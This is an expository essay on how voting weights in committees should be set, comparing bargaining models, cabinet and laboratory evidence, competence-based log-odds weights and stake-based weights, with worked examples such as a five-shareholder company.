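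The result does not depend much on who gets to propose. If all five shareholders were equally likely to propose, small proposers would invite the large one three times in four, and the expected shares would still be 3/7 and 1/7. Shareholders who propose less often are invited more often, which keeps the expected shares the same as long as the large shareholder proposes no more than half the time and the small ones divide the other turns equally.

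The large shareholder's 3/7, or 43%, is well below its Shapley–Shubik index of 3/5 and its Penrose–Banzhaf index of 7/11. In their 2001 working paper of the same title, Snyder and colleagues list this distribution of votes among those with the widest gap. They explain that the indices treat coalitions or orderings as equally likely, however expensive the members are, whereas bargainers avoid expensive partners. The large shareholder is decisive in most of the ways the others can vote, but it can't charge more than the combined price of the three small shareholders who could replace it.

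### The proposer's advantage

Shareholders' expected shares of the pool are proportional to their votes, but no actual division is proportional. A small shareholder who gets to propose receives $400,000 instead of the expected $100,000, while at least one other shareholder receives nothing. The proposer's partners accept modest shares because they might be left out next time.

Proposing also raises the large shareholder's payoff by $300,000, from $300,000 to $600,000. Every proposer gains the same amount because the gain equals the price of the three votes the coalition doesn't need. A higher quota reduces the gain if votes still cost the same. Discounting increases it because partners who lose by waiting accept less.

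A dummy, a member whose vote never affects the outcome, can still gain from the chance to propose. In the 2001 paper, Snyder and colleagues apply the game to the Council of Ministers of 1958 and give each of the six governments an equal chance to propose. Luxembourg is a dummy, so the others never offer it a share. But when it proposes, it can form a winning coalition by offering 5/7 of the prize and keep 2/7, so its expected share is 1/21, or 4.8%. This is close to its 5.9% of the votes.

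When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Communities in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell to 3.4%. Its Penrose–Banzhaf index rose from zero to 1.6%, while its expected share in the bargaining game fell to 3.5%. The bargaining result sounds more sensible, but it assumes that Luxembourg sometimes makes proposals, whereas the Commission made the proposals in the decisions where Luxembourg was a dummy.

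If prices are proportional to weights, delegates should also have votes in proportion to the populations they represent, not to the square roots of those populations. A country with four times the population would then expect four times as much, which is the same amount per head. Gelman and colleagues reached the same conclusion from election results.

### When votes do not all cost the same

The general proof that Snyder and colleagues published in 2005 applies to committees in which each member is identical to enough others, and few real committees are like that. Montero's *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting* gives the exact condition for payoffs to be proportional to weights under any weighted rule in which members' chances of proposing match their weights.

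If every vote cost the same, proposers would form only the winning coalitions with the smallest total weight. Montero proves that expected shares are proportional to weight if and only if these coalitions can be assigned probabilities that make every member equally likely to be in the one that forms. Otherwise, some members are in excess demand at the proportional price and can charge more.

Rule A meets the condition. If each of the four pairs that contain the large shareholder has probability 1/7, and the coalition of all four small shareholders has probability 3/7, then every shareholder is in the winning coalition with probability 4/7.

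In a committee of four with the rule [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], the members cannot all have the same chance of winning. The member with three votes can win with either of the two-vote members, and otherwise the three smaller members must all unite. The one-vote member therefore wins only when both two-vote members do. The three smaller members would have equal chances only if their coalition formed every time, and the largest member would then never win.

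Both sides need the two-vote members, so their price rises. The expected shares are 5/14, 4/14, 4/14 and 1/14, where proportional shares would be 3/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8. Suppose each two-vote member, when proposing, chooses the three-vote member half the time and the other two members half the time. The one-vote member's expected share is then

1/8 × 6/14 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/14 = 1/14

because it keeps 6/14 when it proposes, after paying 4/14 to each of the two-vote members, and receives 1/14 when one of them invites it. A vote held by a two-vote member is worth twice as much as the vote held by the one-vote member, since no second one-vote member exists to compete with a two-vote member.

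Shares can also fail to be proportional to votes for a less obvious reason. Consider a committee with a quota of 20, in which five large members have five votes each and nine small members have one each. A winning coalition with exactly 20 votes contains either four large members, or three large and five small ones. A large member is therefore in at least 3/5 of the coalitions that form, and a small one in at most 5/9. Each large member expects about 5.6 times as much as each small one, although it has only five times as many votes. Adding or removing one small member makes the shares proportional again.

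Veto players are an extreme case. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], the largest member has half the votes but expects the whole prize if discounting is negligible, because every winning coalition needs it and the other two can only compete to be its partner. The same would be true of the company under rule A if the quota rose from four to five.

Montero checked the condition against 378 coalition governments in 14 countries, using the same data as Snyder and colleagues. The model predicts proportional shares in 69% of them, ranging from 28% in Italy to 100% in Australia and Austria. The overall figure falls to 59% without the trivial cases, in which one party has a majority or all parties with any power are equal. Where the condition fails, many of the larger parties still come close to their proportional share, and the smallest often miss it by the most. In Belgium in 1972, the weights were 7, 6, 4, 3,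 3 and 1. The smallest party could expect 1.8% of the prize instead of its proportional 4.2%, while the two largest could expect equal shares despite their different weights.

### Evidence from cabinet posts

In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson suggested that parties in a coalition government each receive a share of the ministries in proportion to the seats they contribute to the government's total. Later studies found such a close fit that political scientists call this Gamson's Law. The law implies no proposer's advantage, whereas in the Baron–Ferejohn game the party that puts the government together, known as the formateur, should receive much more than its partners.

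In 1999, Massimo Morelli derived a result like Gamson's from a different procedure, demand bargaining. Members take turns to say how much they want, and a coalition forms as soon as a winning group's demands fit within the total. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli work out a version for rule A in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (2005). Whoever goes first, the large shareholder receives 3/4 of the prize whenever it is in the winning coalition, and its partner receives 1/4. The large shareholder is left out only if it speaks last, so it wins 97% of the time and receives 73% of the prize on average, more than its share under either index.

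Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2003), in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, compared these theories using the governments of 13 European countries and Australia from 1946 to 2001. Earlier studies had measured a party's strength by its seats. Ansolabehere and colleagues first converted the seats in every parliament without a majority party into minimum integer weights with an algorithm. Parties with 6, 5, 5 and 1 seats, for example, have weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Some parties with as many as 10% of the seats had no weight.

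They then estimated the equation

share of posts = a + b × (1 if the party is formateur, otherwise 0) + c × share of voting weight

where c is the price of weight and b is the formateur's bonus. The table shows what each theory predicts and what they found from 682 observations of parties in government.

| | Price of weight (c) | Formateur's bonus (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Baron–Ferejohn prediction | 1 | about 0.45 |
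| Demand-bargaining prediction | nearly 2 | 0 |
| Estimate with all posts equal | 1.12 | 0.15 |
| Estimate with the prime minister counted as three posts | 0.98 | 0.25 |

The price is close to the Baron–Ferejohn prediction, but the formateur's bonus is a third of what the theory predicts. The bonus is 0.15, or about two posts in an average cabinet of 15. The prediction was closer in the 36 parliaments where three parties had equal weight. The formateur received 63% of the posts on average in those parliaments, compared with a predicted 67%.

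The equation also failed two of the researchers' checks. The constant a should be zero, but it came to 0.07, or about one post per party. The size of the bonus implies a price of about 1.55, when it should imply the same price as c. Part of the reason may be that ministries cannot be divided, or that every partner gets at least one out of fairness.

### Did formateurs really have an advantage?

Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu, in *Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation*, dispute even this modest support for the theory. In the data, 249 of the 250 formateurs were also the party of the eventual prime minister. The only exception was an Italian government of 1993 led by a prime minister from outside the parties. The researcher who supplied the data confirmed that whoever ended up as prime minister was normally coded as formateur. The equation therefore used the premiership to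 help explain a total that included the premiership.

When Laver and colleagues left the premiership out of the count, the bonus fell from 0.15 to 0.08, with a standard error of 0.05. It disappeared when they also accounted for seats. They then tried to identify formateurs from news reports written before each government took office, and concluded that it could not be done. After the 2005 German election, for example, Gerhard Schröder and Angela Merkel both claimed the right to lead the government.

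The criticism makes the measured bonus unreliable, but it doesn't prove that proposers have no advantage. Party leaders regard the premiership as by far the most valuable post, and taking it may be how a successful proposer benefits. To find out, researchers would need to identify the proposer before knowing who won.

The second finding contradicts the price view. When Laver and colleagues included both seats and minimum integer weights in the equation, seats had a coefficient of 0.94 and weights only 0.26, which was not significantly different from zero. Parties seem to be rewarded for seats that give them no new way to form a government. This is just as much a problem for power indices, which also depend only on which coalitions can win.

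Laver and colleagues also object to the proof that relies on copying members, because the copied committee is a different game. An apex game with two copies of every member, for instance, is no longer an apex game. They add that the proof would work equally well with raw seats as the weights, although shares can't be proportional to both sets of weights. Montero's condition doesn't require copies, and it almost never holds for raw seats. In the German parliament of 2014, four parties had 311, 192, 64 and 63 seats, with 316 needed to win. These seats produce the same winning coalitions as rule B. If prices were proportional to seats, the cheapest coalition would always be the three smaller parties with 319 seats, and nobody would invite the largest party. The theoretical objection is therefore much weaker than the evidence about seats.

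### Evidence from the laboratory

Experimenters can control who proposes and give people extra votes that don't affect which coalitions win. In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (2003), Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli had groups of three students divide $30. In some groups each student had 33 votes, and in others two had 45 and one had 9. Any two students could always pass a proposal, so in the Baron–Ferejohn game the proposer should keep two-thirds of the money regardless of their votes. Under Gamson's Law, a student with 45 votes who forms a coalition with the 9-vote student should take 83%.

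The extra votes made almost no difference to how much proposers kept, which averaged between 49% and 55% of the money in every version. At first, students with 45 votes asked for slightly more than students with 9, but the gap disappeared among experienced players. Proposers kept less than two-thirds because other players turned down nearly all offers below a third of the money and a fair number of those between a third and a half. Given these refusals, a proposer who kept about half was doing nearly as well as possible.

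In one version, the chance of proposing was proportional to votes, so the student with 9 votes had one chance in eleven. In theory, that student's expected share would remain a third only if the others invited them about 90% of the time. Experienced players with 45 votes included the 9-vote student in 77% of their proposals and each other in 47%. (The figures total more than 100% because some proposals included everyone.) The students seem to have noticed, as the theory predicts, that someone who rarely gets to propose will accept a smaller share.

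Fréchette and colleagues tested rule A in a 2005 study. Groups of five students divided $60. One student in each group had three votes and the others had one each, and each student's chance of proposing a division was proportional to their votes. The table shows the results for proposals that passed with no more members than they needed.

| | Baron–Ferejohn prediction | New players | Experienced players |
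|---|---|---|---|
| Large player's share when it proposes | 86% | 72% | 67% |
| Small proposer's share with the large player as partner | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| Small proposer's share with three small partners | 57% | 32% | 33% |
| How often small proposers choose the large player | 25% | 70% | 74% |

The large player responded to offers much as the theory predicts. It refused nearly every offer below $24 and accepted most above $28, on either side of the predicted cutoff of $25.71. The theory also predicts that small players will accept a seventh of the money, or $8.57, but they seldom accepted so little. A small proposer would have needed to satisfy three other small players, so it usually made its offer to the large player instead.

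The researchers suspected that this reflected fairness between people rather than the price of votes. In another version, they paid the large player only a third of what it won, as though it had to share the money with two colleagues. In theory this should make no difference, but the large player now demanded over 70% when a small player invited it, and small proposers chose it only about 40% of the time. A shareholder who owns three votes may therefore have to settle for less than a party leader who speaks for three members, even if both are in the same bargaining position.

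Other groups played the demand-bargaining version of rule A. In theory the two procedures lead to very different divisions, but the students' actual divisions were much closer together. When Fréchette and colleagues fitted the equations from the cabinet studies to their own data, they couldn't tell from the results which procedure the students had followed, although the same method worked on simulated players who followed the theory exactly. The cabinet estimates are therefore weak evidence of how parties bargain.

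The earlier experiment suggests one way Gamson's Law could appear to hold in cabinet data even if it were false. Fréchette and colleagues simulated players who followed the Baron–Ferejohn theory perfectly and found that shares still rose with nominal votes, because players with more votes proposed more often and so received the proposer's larger share more often. But the effect was too weak to explain the cabinet results. An extra percentage point of the coalition's votes was associated with 0.4 points of the money in the simulation and about 0.8 points of the posts in the cabinet data.

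Later evidence on whether nominal votes matter is mixed. *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining* (Maaser, Traub and Paetzel, 2017) reported strong evidence that they do in five-player groups, but the published version (Maaser, Paetzel and Traub, 2019) concluded that the early effects shrink or disappear as players gain experience. This makes the cabinet results more puzzling, because party leaders are experienced. In *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022) examine whether the timing of members' commitment to a coalition could explain why payoffs in parliaments follow vote shares, while in models bargaining power comes from being pivotal.

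### What would decide between the views

Cabinet studies can't test the price view against the Shapley–Shubik index, because they only observe how the winning coalition divides the posts. The index predicts a member's average share across all the coalitions that might form, including those that leave the member with nothing. A fair test would follow a committee with fixed weights as it shared out benefits many times, and would include the times a member got nothing. Public spending over many years would be one source of such data.

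Rule A would be a good case to study because forecasts of its large member's share differ widely: 43% in the Baron–Ferejohn game, 60% on the Shapley–Shubik index and 73% under demand bargaining. In the 2005 experiment, the large player's overall share works out to about 52% for new players and 49% for experienced ones, assuming that it proposes three times in seven and that the averages in the table are typical. The version with reduced pay also gives about half. These estimates are crude because they omit the many proposals that included more members than necessary, but they fall between the first two forecasts and support neither.

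The bargaining procedure may also matter. In the chat-room experiment, where people could trade support freely, the indices predicted power better than proportionality did. Testing the same weights under both free and structured bargaining would show whether the procedure explains the difference.

For parliaments, the most useful evidence would come from small changes in seats. In the parliament of 100 where four parties hold 45, 44, 8 and 3 seats, if one seat passes from the second party to the first, the same coalitions can still win, so on either view the division of posts should stay the same. If instead two seats pass from the third party to the fourth, the second and third parties no longer have a majority together, and the second party loses bargaining power without losing a seat. Under Gamson's Law, both changes should only slightly affect the posts of the parties that govern together.

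To measure the proposer's advantage, researchers would also need to know who was first asked to form each government, even when that attempt failed. Daniel Diermeier and Antonio Merlo compiled sequences of these attempts for 12 countries in 1999, according to Ansolabehere and colleagues. Researchers could use such records to compare proposing parties that failed with those that succeeded.

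## The view that weight should follow competence

Power indices and bargaining models describe who gets their way, but they don't show whether the committee decides well. Shareholders, for example, may all want a more valuable company and disagree only about whether an acquisition would raise its value. One answer is then correct, and voting is a way of pooling their judgments. On this view, the best weights are those that make the committee right most often.

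The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of fairly competent members is more reliable than any one of them. If each member is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of 13 more than 99%. Condorcet assumed that all members were equally competent, but Nitzan and Paroush let them differ in competence in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). One of their examples is a firm run by its heads of production, marketing and personnel, who share a goal but may not be equally good at judging how to reach it.

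Nitzan and Paroush proved that the best rule gives a member who is right with probability p a weight of

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A member's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the member is right. It is zero for a member who is right half the time, 0.85 at 70%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present the same theorem, which Shapley had proved independently. They later learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew the mathematics.

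To the objection that nobody can say how competent a committee member is, Shapley and Grofman reply that people who make many predictions, for instance about the price of gold, have a track record, and that where there is no record, members can rate one another. They accept that the theorem doesn't apply when members want different things. It therefore can't be used to decide how to divide a bonus pool.

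### Deriving the weights

Suppose that a proposal is good with probability π, and that each member judges it independently and is right with probability p whether it is good or bad. A vote in favour from such a member is p/(1 − p) times as likely if the proposal is good as if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, each vote in favour multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by this ratio, and each vote against divides them by it:

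odds that it is good = π/(1 − π) × (product of p/(1 − p) over supporters) ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) over opponents)

If good and bad proposals are equally common, and passing a bad one does as much harm as rejecting a good one, the committee should pass the proposal when these odds are above one. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the proposal should pass when its supporters' weights add up to more than its opponents'. No other rule can do better, because this one picks the more likely answer for every possible set of votes. The derivation assumes that members report their judgments honestly.

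Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, allow for a lopsided prior and unequal costs. If rejecting a good proposal is c times as costly as passing a bad one, and W is the total of all the weights, the committee should pass a proposal when

supporters' total weight ≥ W/2 + ½ ln((1 − π) / (cπ))

The members' weights stay the same and only the quota changes. It rises when good proposals are rare or when passing a bad one is a worse mistake than rejecting a good one.

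Some members may also recognise good proposals more reliably than bad ones, just as a physician who trusts a test that gives too many positive results recognises sick patients more reliably than healthy ones. The right weight for such a member is the average of its log-odds of judging correctly when the proposal is good and when it is bad, and adjusting the quota corrects for the member's bias.

### One good judge and four fair ones

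Suppose the company has five shareholders, one of whom is right 90% of the time and the others 70%. The best judge has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.85 each. The total is 5.59, so a winning side needs more than 2.79. The best judge and any one of the others have 3.04 together and win. The four others have 3.39 together and also win, but any three of them have only 2.54 and lose. These are exactly the winning coalitions of rule A.

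Under rule A the company is right if the best judge and at least one other are right, or if the best judge is wrong and all four others are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.3⁴) + 0.1 × 0.7⁴ = 0.893 + 0.024 = 0.917

The table compares this with other ways of distributing the votes. In every case, the best judge has either the most votes or the same number as everyone else, and each other member is right 70% of the time.

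| Rule | How often the company is right |
|---|---|
| A (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 91.7% |
| B (3, 2, 1, 1) | 91.0% |
| C (4, 1, 1, 1), the best judge alone | 90.0% |
| Five members with one vote each | 89.0% |
| D (2, 2, 2, 1) | 86.8% |

Rule A does better than the best judge alone because, on the rare occasions when all four other judges disagree with the best one, the four are right about three times as often. If the company moves from A to B, it loses one independent opinion and 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

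If only a fifth of the proposals that reach the company are good, the best quota rises from 2.79 to 3.49. The best rule is then rule A with a quota of five votes instead of four, which gives the best judge a veto. The same rule is best if good and bad proposals are equally common but passing a bad one does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

### When equal votes or a single expert will do

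Rule A is best for this company if the best judge is right between 84.5% and 96.7% of the time. Below that range, the judge's weight is less than twice anyone else's, and equal votes are best. Above it, the judge outweighs the other four together and should decide alone.

Small changes in competence can therefore change the best rule abruptly. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three members who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The third should decide alone, since a simple majority would be right only 67.3% of the time. If the first member improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes best, at 71.9%. Only the first member's weight has changed, but the first two members together now outweigh the third.

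According to *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* by Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir (2008), only seven rules could be best for a committee of five when the two options are symmetric. These include rules A, C and D, as well as rule B with a fifth member who has no vote. Berend and colleagues also prove that as the best judge gets more votes while everyone else keeps one, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls. For the company, accuracy is 89.0% with equal votes, 91.7% under rule A and 90.0% when the best judge decides alone.

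Equal votes are often nearly as good as the best weights. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a committee with two members who are right 65% of the time and three who are right 80% of the time. The best rule is right 90.2% of the time and a simple majority 89.0%. The difference tends to shrink as the committee grows. If twenty of the company's shareholders, instead of four, were right 70% of the time, the best rule would be right 98.4% of the time, a simple majority 98.0% and the best judge alone 90%. Weighting by competence matters most in small committees whose members differ greatly in ability.

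### When competence has to be estimated

A committee rarely knows its members' true competence, but small errors in its estimates often don't make its decisions less accurate. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that as the estimate for one member moves away from the truth, accuracy falls in steps. It stays the same until the error is large enough to change which coalitions win. If the company believes its best judge is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 90%, it will still choose rule A, and its decisions will be just as accurate.

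Bai and colleagues advise erring on the low side when estimating a member's competence, because overestimating usually does more harm in their numerical example. The advice suits the company's four ordinary members. If the company puts one of them at 80%, accuracy drops by 2.0 points, compared with 0.7 points if it puts the same member at 58%. But for the best judge, underestimating does more harm. If the company puts the judge at 84%, it gives everyone equal votes and accuracy drops by 2.7 points, whereas at 97% it lets the judge decide alone and accuracy drops by 1.7 points.

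Bai and colleagues also prove two results for estimates of competence that are neither too high nor too low on average. First, the accuracy a committee calculates from its estimates equals, on average, the accuracy it achieves. Second, the accuracy lost by not knowing members' true competence has an upper limit, which shrinks as the estimates improve. If every shareholder's true competence is within five points of the estimate, the limit for the company is 3.9 points, but the loss in the worst case is about 0.5 points.

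Estimates from short track records can be much further off than that. A member who is right 70% of the time has a 17% chance of being right five times in a row, so after five decisions there is a 52% chance that at least one of the four ordinary shareholders has a perfect record. Putting that observed 100% into the formula gives the member an infinite weight, which makes them a dictator.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, simulated committees of five to see how much evidence the log-odds formula needs. They compared it with the cruder weight p − ½, which can never exceed one half. In one test, log-odds weights did better once each member had a record of about 13 decisions. In another, where members' competence could be anything from 0 to 100%, it took about 60. Few boards have voted on 60 comparable acquisitions with known outcomes.

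A better method starts from a prior belief about competence. If all levels of competence are equally likely beforehand, a member who has been right k times out of m should have a weight of ln((1 + k)/(1 + m − k)). Five correct decisions out of five then give a weight of 1.79, the same as for someone who is known to be right 86% of the time. These weights beat both alternatives in the second test, where this prior was true, no matter how short the record was.

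If nobody ever learns which decisions were right, a committee can still estimate competence from how often each member agrees with the majority. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports that this gives a good approximation to competence and to the best weights. In the company's case, however, it would understate the best judge's competence and overstate everyone else's. The best judge would agree with a simple majority 86% of the time and each of the others 75%, partly because each member's own vote counts towards the majority. Weights based on these figures would lead the company to equal votes.

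*Towards Group Learning* (2022) builds experts' weights from several judges' estimates of their competence. Each judge scores every expert by the log-odds of the competence they perceive. In *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami (2025) update the weights after each decision and apply the method to committees of language models. They caution that log-odds weights have been proved best only for choices between two options.

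### When members make the same mistakes

Correlated judgments are a more serious problem for the formula. Suppose the four ordinary shareholders all rely on the same analyst, who is right 70% of the time. They always vote together, so under rule A they outvote the best judge, and the company is right 70% of the time instead of 91.7%. Even if they follow the analyst on only 8% of decisions and think independently about the rest, the company would do slightly better by letting the best judge decide alone.

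Grofman and colleagues consider a group in which everyone is right 60% of the time but each member copies an opinion leader with probability 0.2. In a large group, the leader's followers are enough to tip the result either way, so the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many more members join. They calculate that when a large bloc votes the same way, each vote after the first should count for less, at about two-thirds of its normal weight with these figures.

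Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping members whose judgments are related into blocs, finding the best rule inside each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as if it were one member. The four shareholders who always follow the analyst would together have a weight of 0.85, so the best judge would rightly decide.

Sometimes the best rule is not a weighted one. Shapley and Grofman imagine that an opponent always deceives one of three members, nobody knows which, while each of the other two is right 90% of the time. If the committee is unanimous, it must be wrong, because the deceived member is. A simple majority is right 81% of the time, but a committee that followed two-to-one majorities and did the opposite of unanimous ones would be right 82% of the time. No weighted rule can do this, because under a weighted rule extra support can never defeat a proposal.

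Their example is contrived, but it illustrates a general point. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites Ladha's 1992 finding that strong positive correlation can keep even a very large majority from approaching certainty, while negative correlation can make a majority more accurate. It also cites Kaniovski's 2010 finding that committees with the same correlation between each pair of members can differ greatly in accuracy. A committee that knows its members' competence and how often each pair agrees may therefore not know how reliable it is.

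### Weights set by money or population

Buying shares or contributing money to the IMF does not make anyone a better judge. If an ordinary shareholder holds the three votes in rule A and the best judge has only one, the company is right 79.1% of the time, compared with 89.0% under equal votes. That is a loss of 9.9 points, whereas giving the three votes to the best judge gains 2.7 points over equal votes. The company should therefore prefer equal votes unless it is at least 79% sure who its best judge is.

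Weights can be much rougher in large electorates. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that if voters are independent, everyone keeps at least a minimum weight, and weights are suitably correlated with competence, the majority is almost certain to become reliable as the electorate grows. The correlation need not be perfect. This result would help defend voting by shares if people who judge companies well tend to own more shares, but it gives little assurance for a company with five shareholders.

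To apply unequal weights, a committee must know who cast each vote, which is a problem if ballots are secret. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that simple majority is the best rule that treats all members alike, even if their abilities differ, when good and bad proposals are symmetric and the number of members is odd.

Competence is therefore a weak justification for most of the unequal weights in use. A shareholder with three-sevenths of the company may be no wiser than the others but has more to lose from a bad acquisition.

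## The view that weight should follow what members stand to gain or lose

Committee members can disagree even when all of them are well informed. Suppose a company's shareholders vote on whether to pay out the year's profit or reinvest it. Some need the cash and others would rather let the company grow, and neither side is mistaken. Competence doesn't help set the weights here, but a shareholder with three shares has three times as much money at stake as a shareholder with one. On this view, the first shareholder should have about three times as many votes.

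The argument is utilitarian, holding that the best rule gives members the largest total gain on average. Equal votes can do badly by this standard when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) give the examples of wheelchair ramps and of mask requirements, which matter most to people with weak immune systems. In *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, Azrieli (2015) gives the example of a hiring decision in an academic department, which matters most to the people who work in the same field as the candidate.

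### Weights for countries in a union

*On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) applies the idea to unions in which one representative votes for each country. If 62% of a country's citizens favour a proposal, 38% oppose it and all of them care equally, the country's net gain from passing it corresponds to 24% of its population. Barberà and Jackson prove that a country's weight should be the average size of this net gain, given how its representative votes. A large country should therefore have little weight if its representative's votes have little to do with what its citizens want.

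The proof assumes that opinions in different countries are independent. Otherwise, one country's vote would also be evidence about what people want elsewhere, and the best rule would generally be more complicated than a weighted vote.

Suppose that two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. Every citizen is equally likely to be for or against a proposal, gaining 1 from the preferred result and losing 1 from the other. The third country's representative follows the majority there, which is three to nothing a quarter of the time and two to one otherwise. Its weight should be

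1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5

With weights of 1, 1 and 1.5, any two countries can win, so the best rule is one vote per country. It gives the five citizens a total expected gain of 1.75. Weights proportional to population would let the third country decide alone, and the total would be 1.5.

The table shows what happens as the third country grows. Barberà and Jackson report expected utilities, which the last two columns convert into chances.

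| Citizens in the third country | Its best weight | Who can win | Chance that a citizen of a small country gets their way | Chance that a citizen of the third country does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Any two countries | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.5 | Any two countries | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 1.875 | Any two countries | 75% | 59.4% |
| 7 | 2.19 | The third country alone | 50% | 65.6% |

When the third country has seven citizens, it outweighs the other two together, and their citizens do no better than they would with a coin toss. The rule with the largest total can therefore be very unequal.

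To see how weights should vary with population in general, Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks of equal size, such as farmers or union members. They assume that everyone in a block agrees and that different blocks form their opinions independently.

If blocks are the same size everywhere, a larger country has more of them, and their opinions partly cancel out. The average surplus then grows with the square root of the population, so the weights are close to those of Penrose's square-root law. If every country has the same number of blocks, a larger country has larger blocks, and its weight should be proportional to its population. Even in the extreme case where everyone within each country agrees, proportional weights give the largest total, but citizens of large countries get their way more often. To give every citizen the same chance of getting their way in that case, a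 designer would have to give each country one vote.

European governments have proposed weights of both kinds. The Nice Treaty of 2000 gave large states a smaller share of the votes than their share of the population, while the draft European Constitution of 2003 made weights proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson found that their weights for blocks of a million people accounted for 96% of the variation in the Nice weights, compared with 81% for population alone. The close fit suggests what the negotiators would have had to believe about public opinion, but it isn't evidence that they were right. Barberà and Jackson expect the truth to lie between the two models, since Malta probably has fewer blocks than Germany but more than one. The election results that Gelman and colleagues studied favour weights close to proportional.

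The quota depends separately on how much a citizen loses from an unwanted change compared with the gain from a wanted one. If citizens who oppose a change lose γ times as much from it as its supporters gain, the quota should be a fraction γ/(γ + 1) of the total weight. The Nice Treaty's 73.9% quota would be right if γ were about 3, and the draft Constitution's 65% if γ were 1.86.

### Why only yes or no can count

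A committee could also ask its members how strongly they feel and use their answers. *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) shows that a committee gains nothing by this when it is choosing between two options and its members can't pay one another. The result assumes that each member privately knows what it would gain or lose from the proposal, that one member's gain or loss gives no information about another's, and that everyone knows how likely the various gains and losses are.

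If claiming a gain of $5,000 gave the proposal a better chance of passing than claiming $1,000, every member in favour would claim $5,000. For members to have no reason to lie, all claims in favour must give the proposal the same chance, averaged over what the other members might report. The same is true of all claims against. Economists call a rule that meets this condition incentive compatible.

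A rule could still respond to strong feelings in some cases and offset this in others, so that the proposal's average chance of passing stayed the same. But the committee could replace it with a rule that depends only on who is in favour and, for each set of supporters, passes the proposal as often as the original rule did on average. Every member would expect the same gain as before and would still have no reason to lie.

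It remains to decide which groups of supporters should win. Let a be a member's average gain from the proposal when it is in favour, and b its average loss when it is against. The total is largest if the proposal passes when

sum of a over supporters > sum of b over opponents

Adding the supporters' b to both sides turns this into an ordinary weighted vote:

sum of (a + b) over supporters > sum of b over all members

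A member's weight is therefore a + b, which measures what it expects to gain from getting its way, counting both the cases where it favours the proposal and those where it opposes it. The quota depends only on the losses. Members always do best by voting honestly, since a vote in favour can only help the proposal.

Azrieli and Kim's main theorem uses a weaker standard than the largest total, called interim incentive efficiency. A rule meets this standard if no other incentive-compatible rule would make some member better off and none worse off, judged when each member knows its own gain or loss but not the others'. Azrieli and Kim prove that weighted majority rules meet this standard and that no other incentive-compatible rule does.

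This is a strong argument for voting by weight, but it doesn't help a committee choose the weights. Even rule C, in which one shareholder decides everything, is efficient, because any change would make that shareholder worse off. Counting some members' gains and losses more heavily than others' can justify any weights and any quota. The weights a + b are best only for someone who counts a dollar as equally important whoever gains or loses it.

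### A vote among three partners

Suppose three partners vote on whether to move their firm's office, and each is equally likely to be for or against. On average, the first partner gains $3,000 from a move they favour and loses $6,000 from one they oppose. The other two gain or lose $2,000 each.

| Partners in favour | Their gain | Opponents' loss | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $7,000 | $0 | Move |
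| The first and one other (two ways) | $5,000 | $2,000 | Move |
| The second and third | $4,000 | $6,000 | Stay |
| The first alone | $3,000 | $4,000 | Stay |
| The second or third alone (two ways) | $2,000 | $8,000 | Stay |
| None | $0 | $10,000 | Stay |

In thousands of dollars, the first partner's vote counts for 3 in favour and 6 against, while each of the others' counts for 2 either way. The formula adds these to give weights of 9, 4 and 4, and a move needs more than 10 to pass. The first partner therefore has a veto but needs one other partner to pass a move, so the rule is equivalent to [3; 2, 1, 1]. If the first partner's loss were also $3,000, the weights would be 6, 4 and 4, and a move would need more than 7. Any two partners could then pass it, so the first partner would have no more influence than the others despite its larger stake.

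Under the best rule, the partners gain $1,625 per vote on average. They would gain $1,500 if the first partner decided alone and $1,375 under simple majority.

Barberà and Jackson also consider a union in which one country's vote against counts for more than its vote in favour. In their example, that country has a veto and majority rule otherwise applies. An ordinary weighted rule can do this, although they say that none can. With three countries, weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a quota of 3 give the same results. One weight per member and a suitable quota can always replace separate weights for yes and no votes.

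### Hidden and exaggerated stakes

Only the members know how much a decision matters to them, and all of them have a reason to exaggerate. The weights a + b partly avoid this problem because the committee sets them in advance from average stakes, so no one has to say how strongly they feel on the day of the vote. But members still have a reason to exaggerate when the weights are set. Weighting by stakes therefore works best when the stakes are on public record, as shareholdings are, and less well when, say, residents vote on where to build a park.

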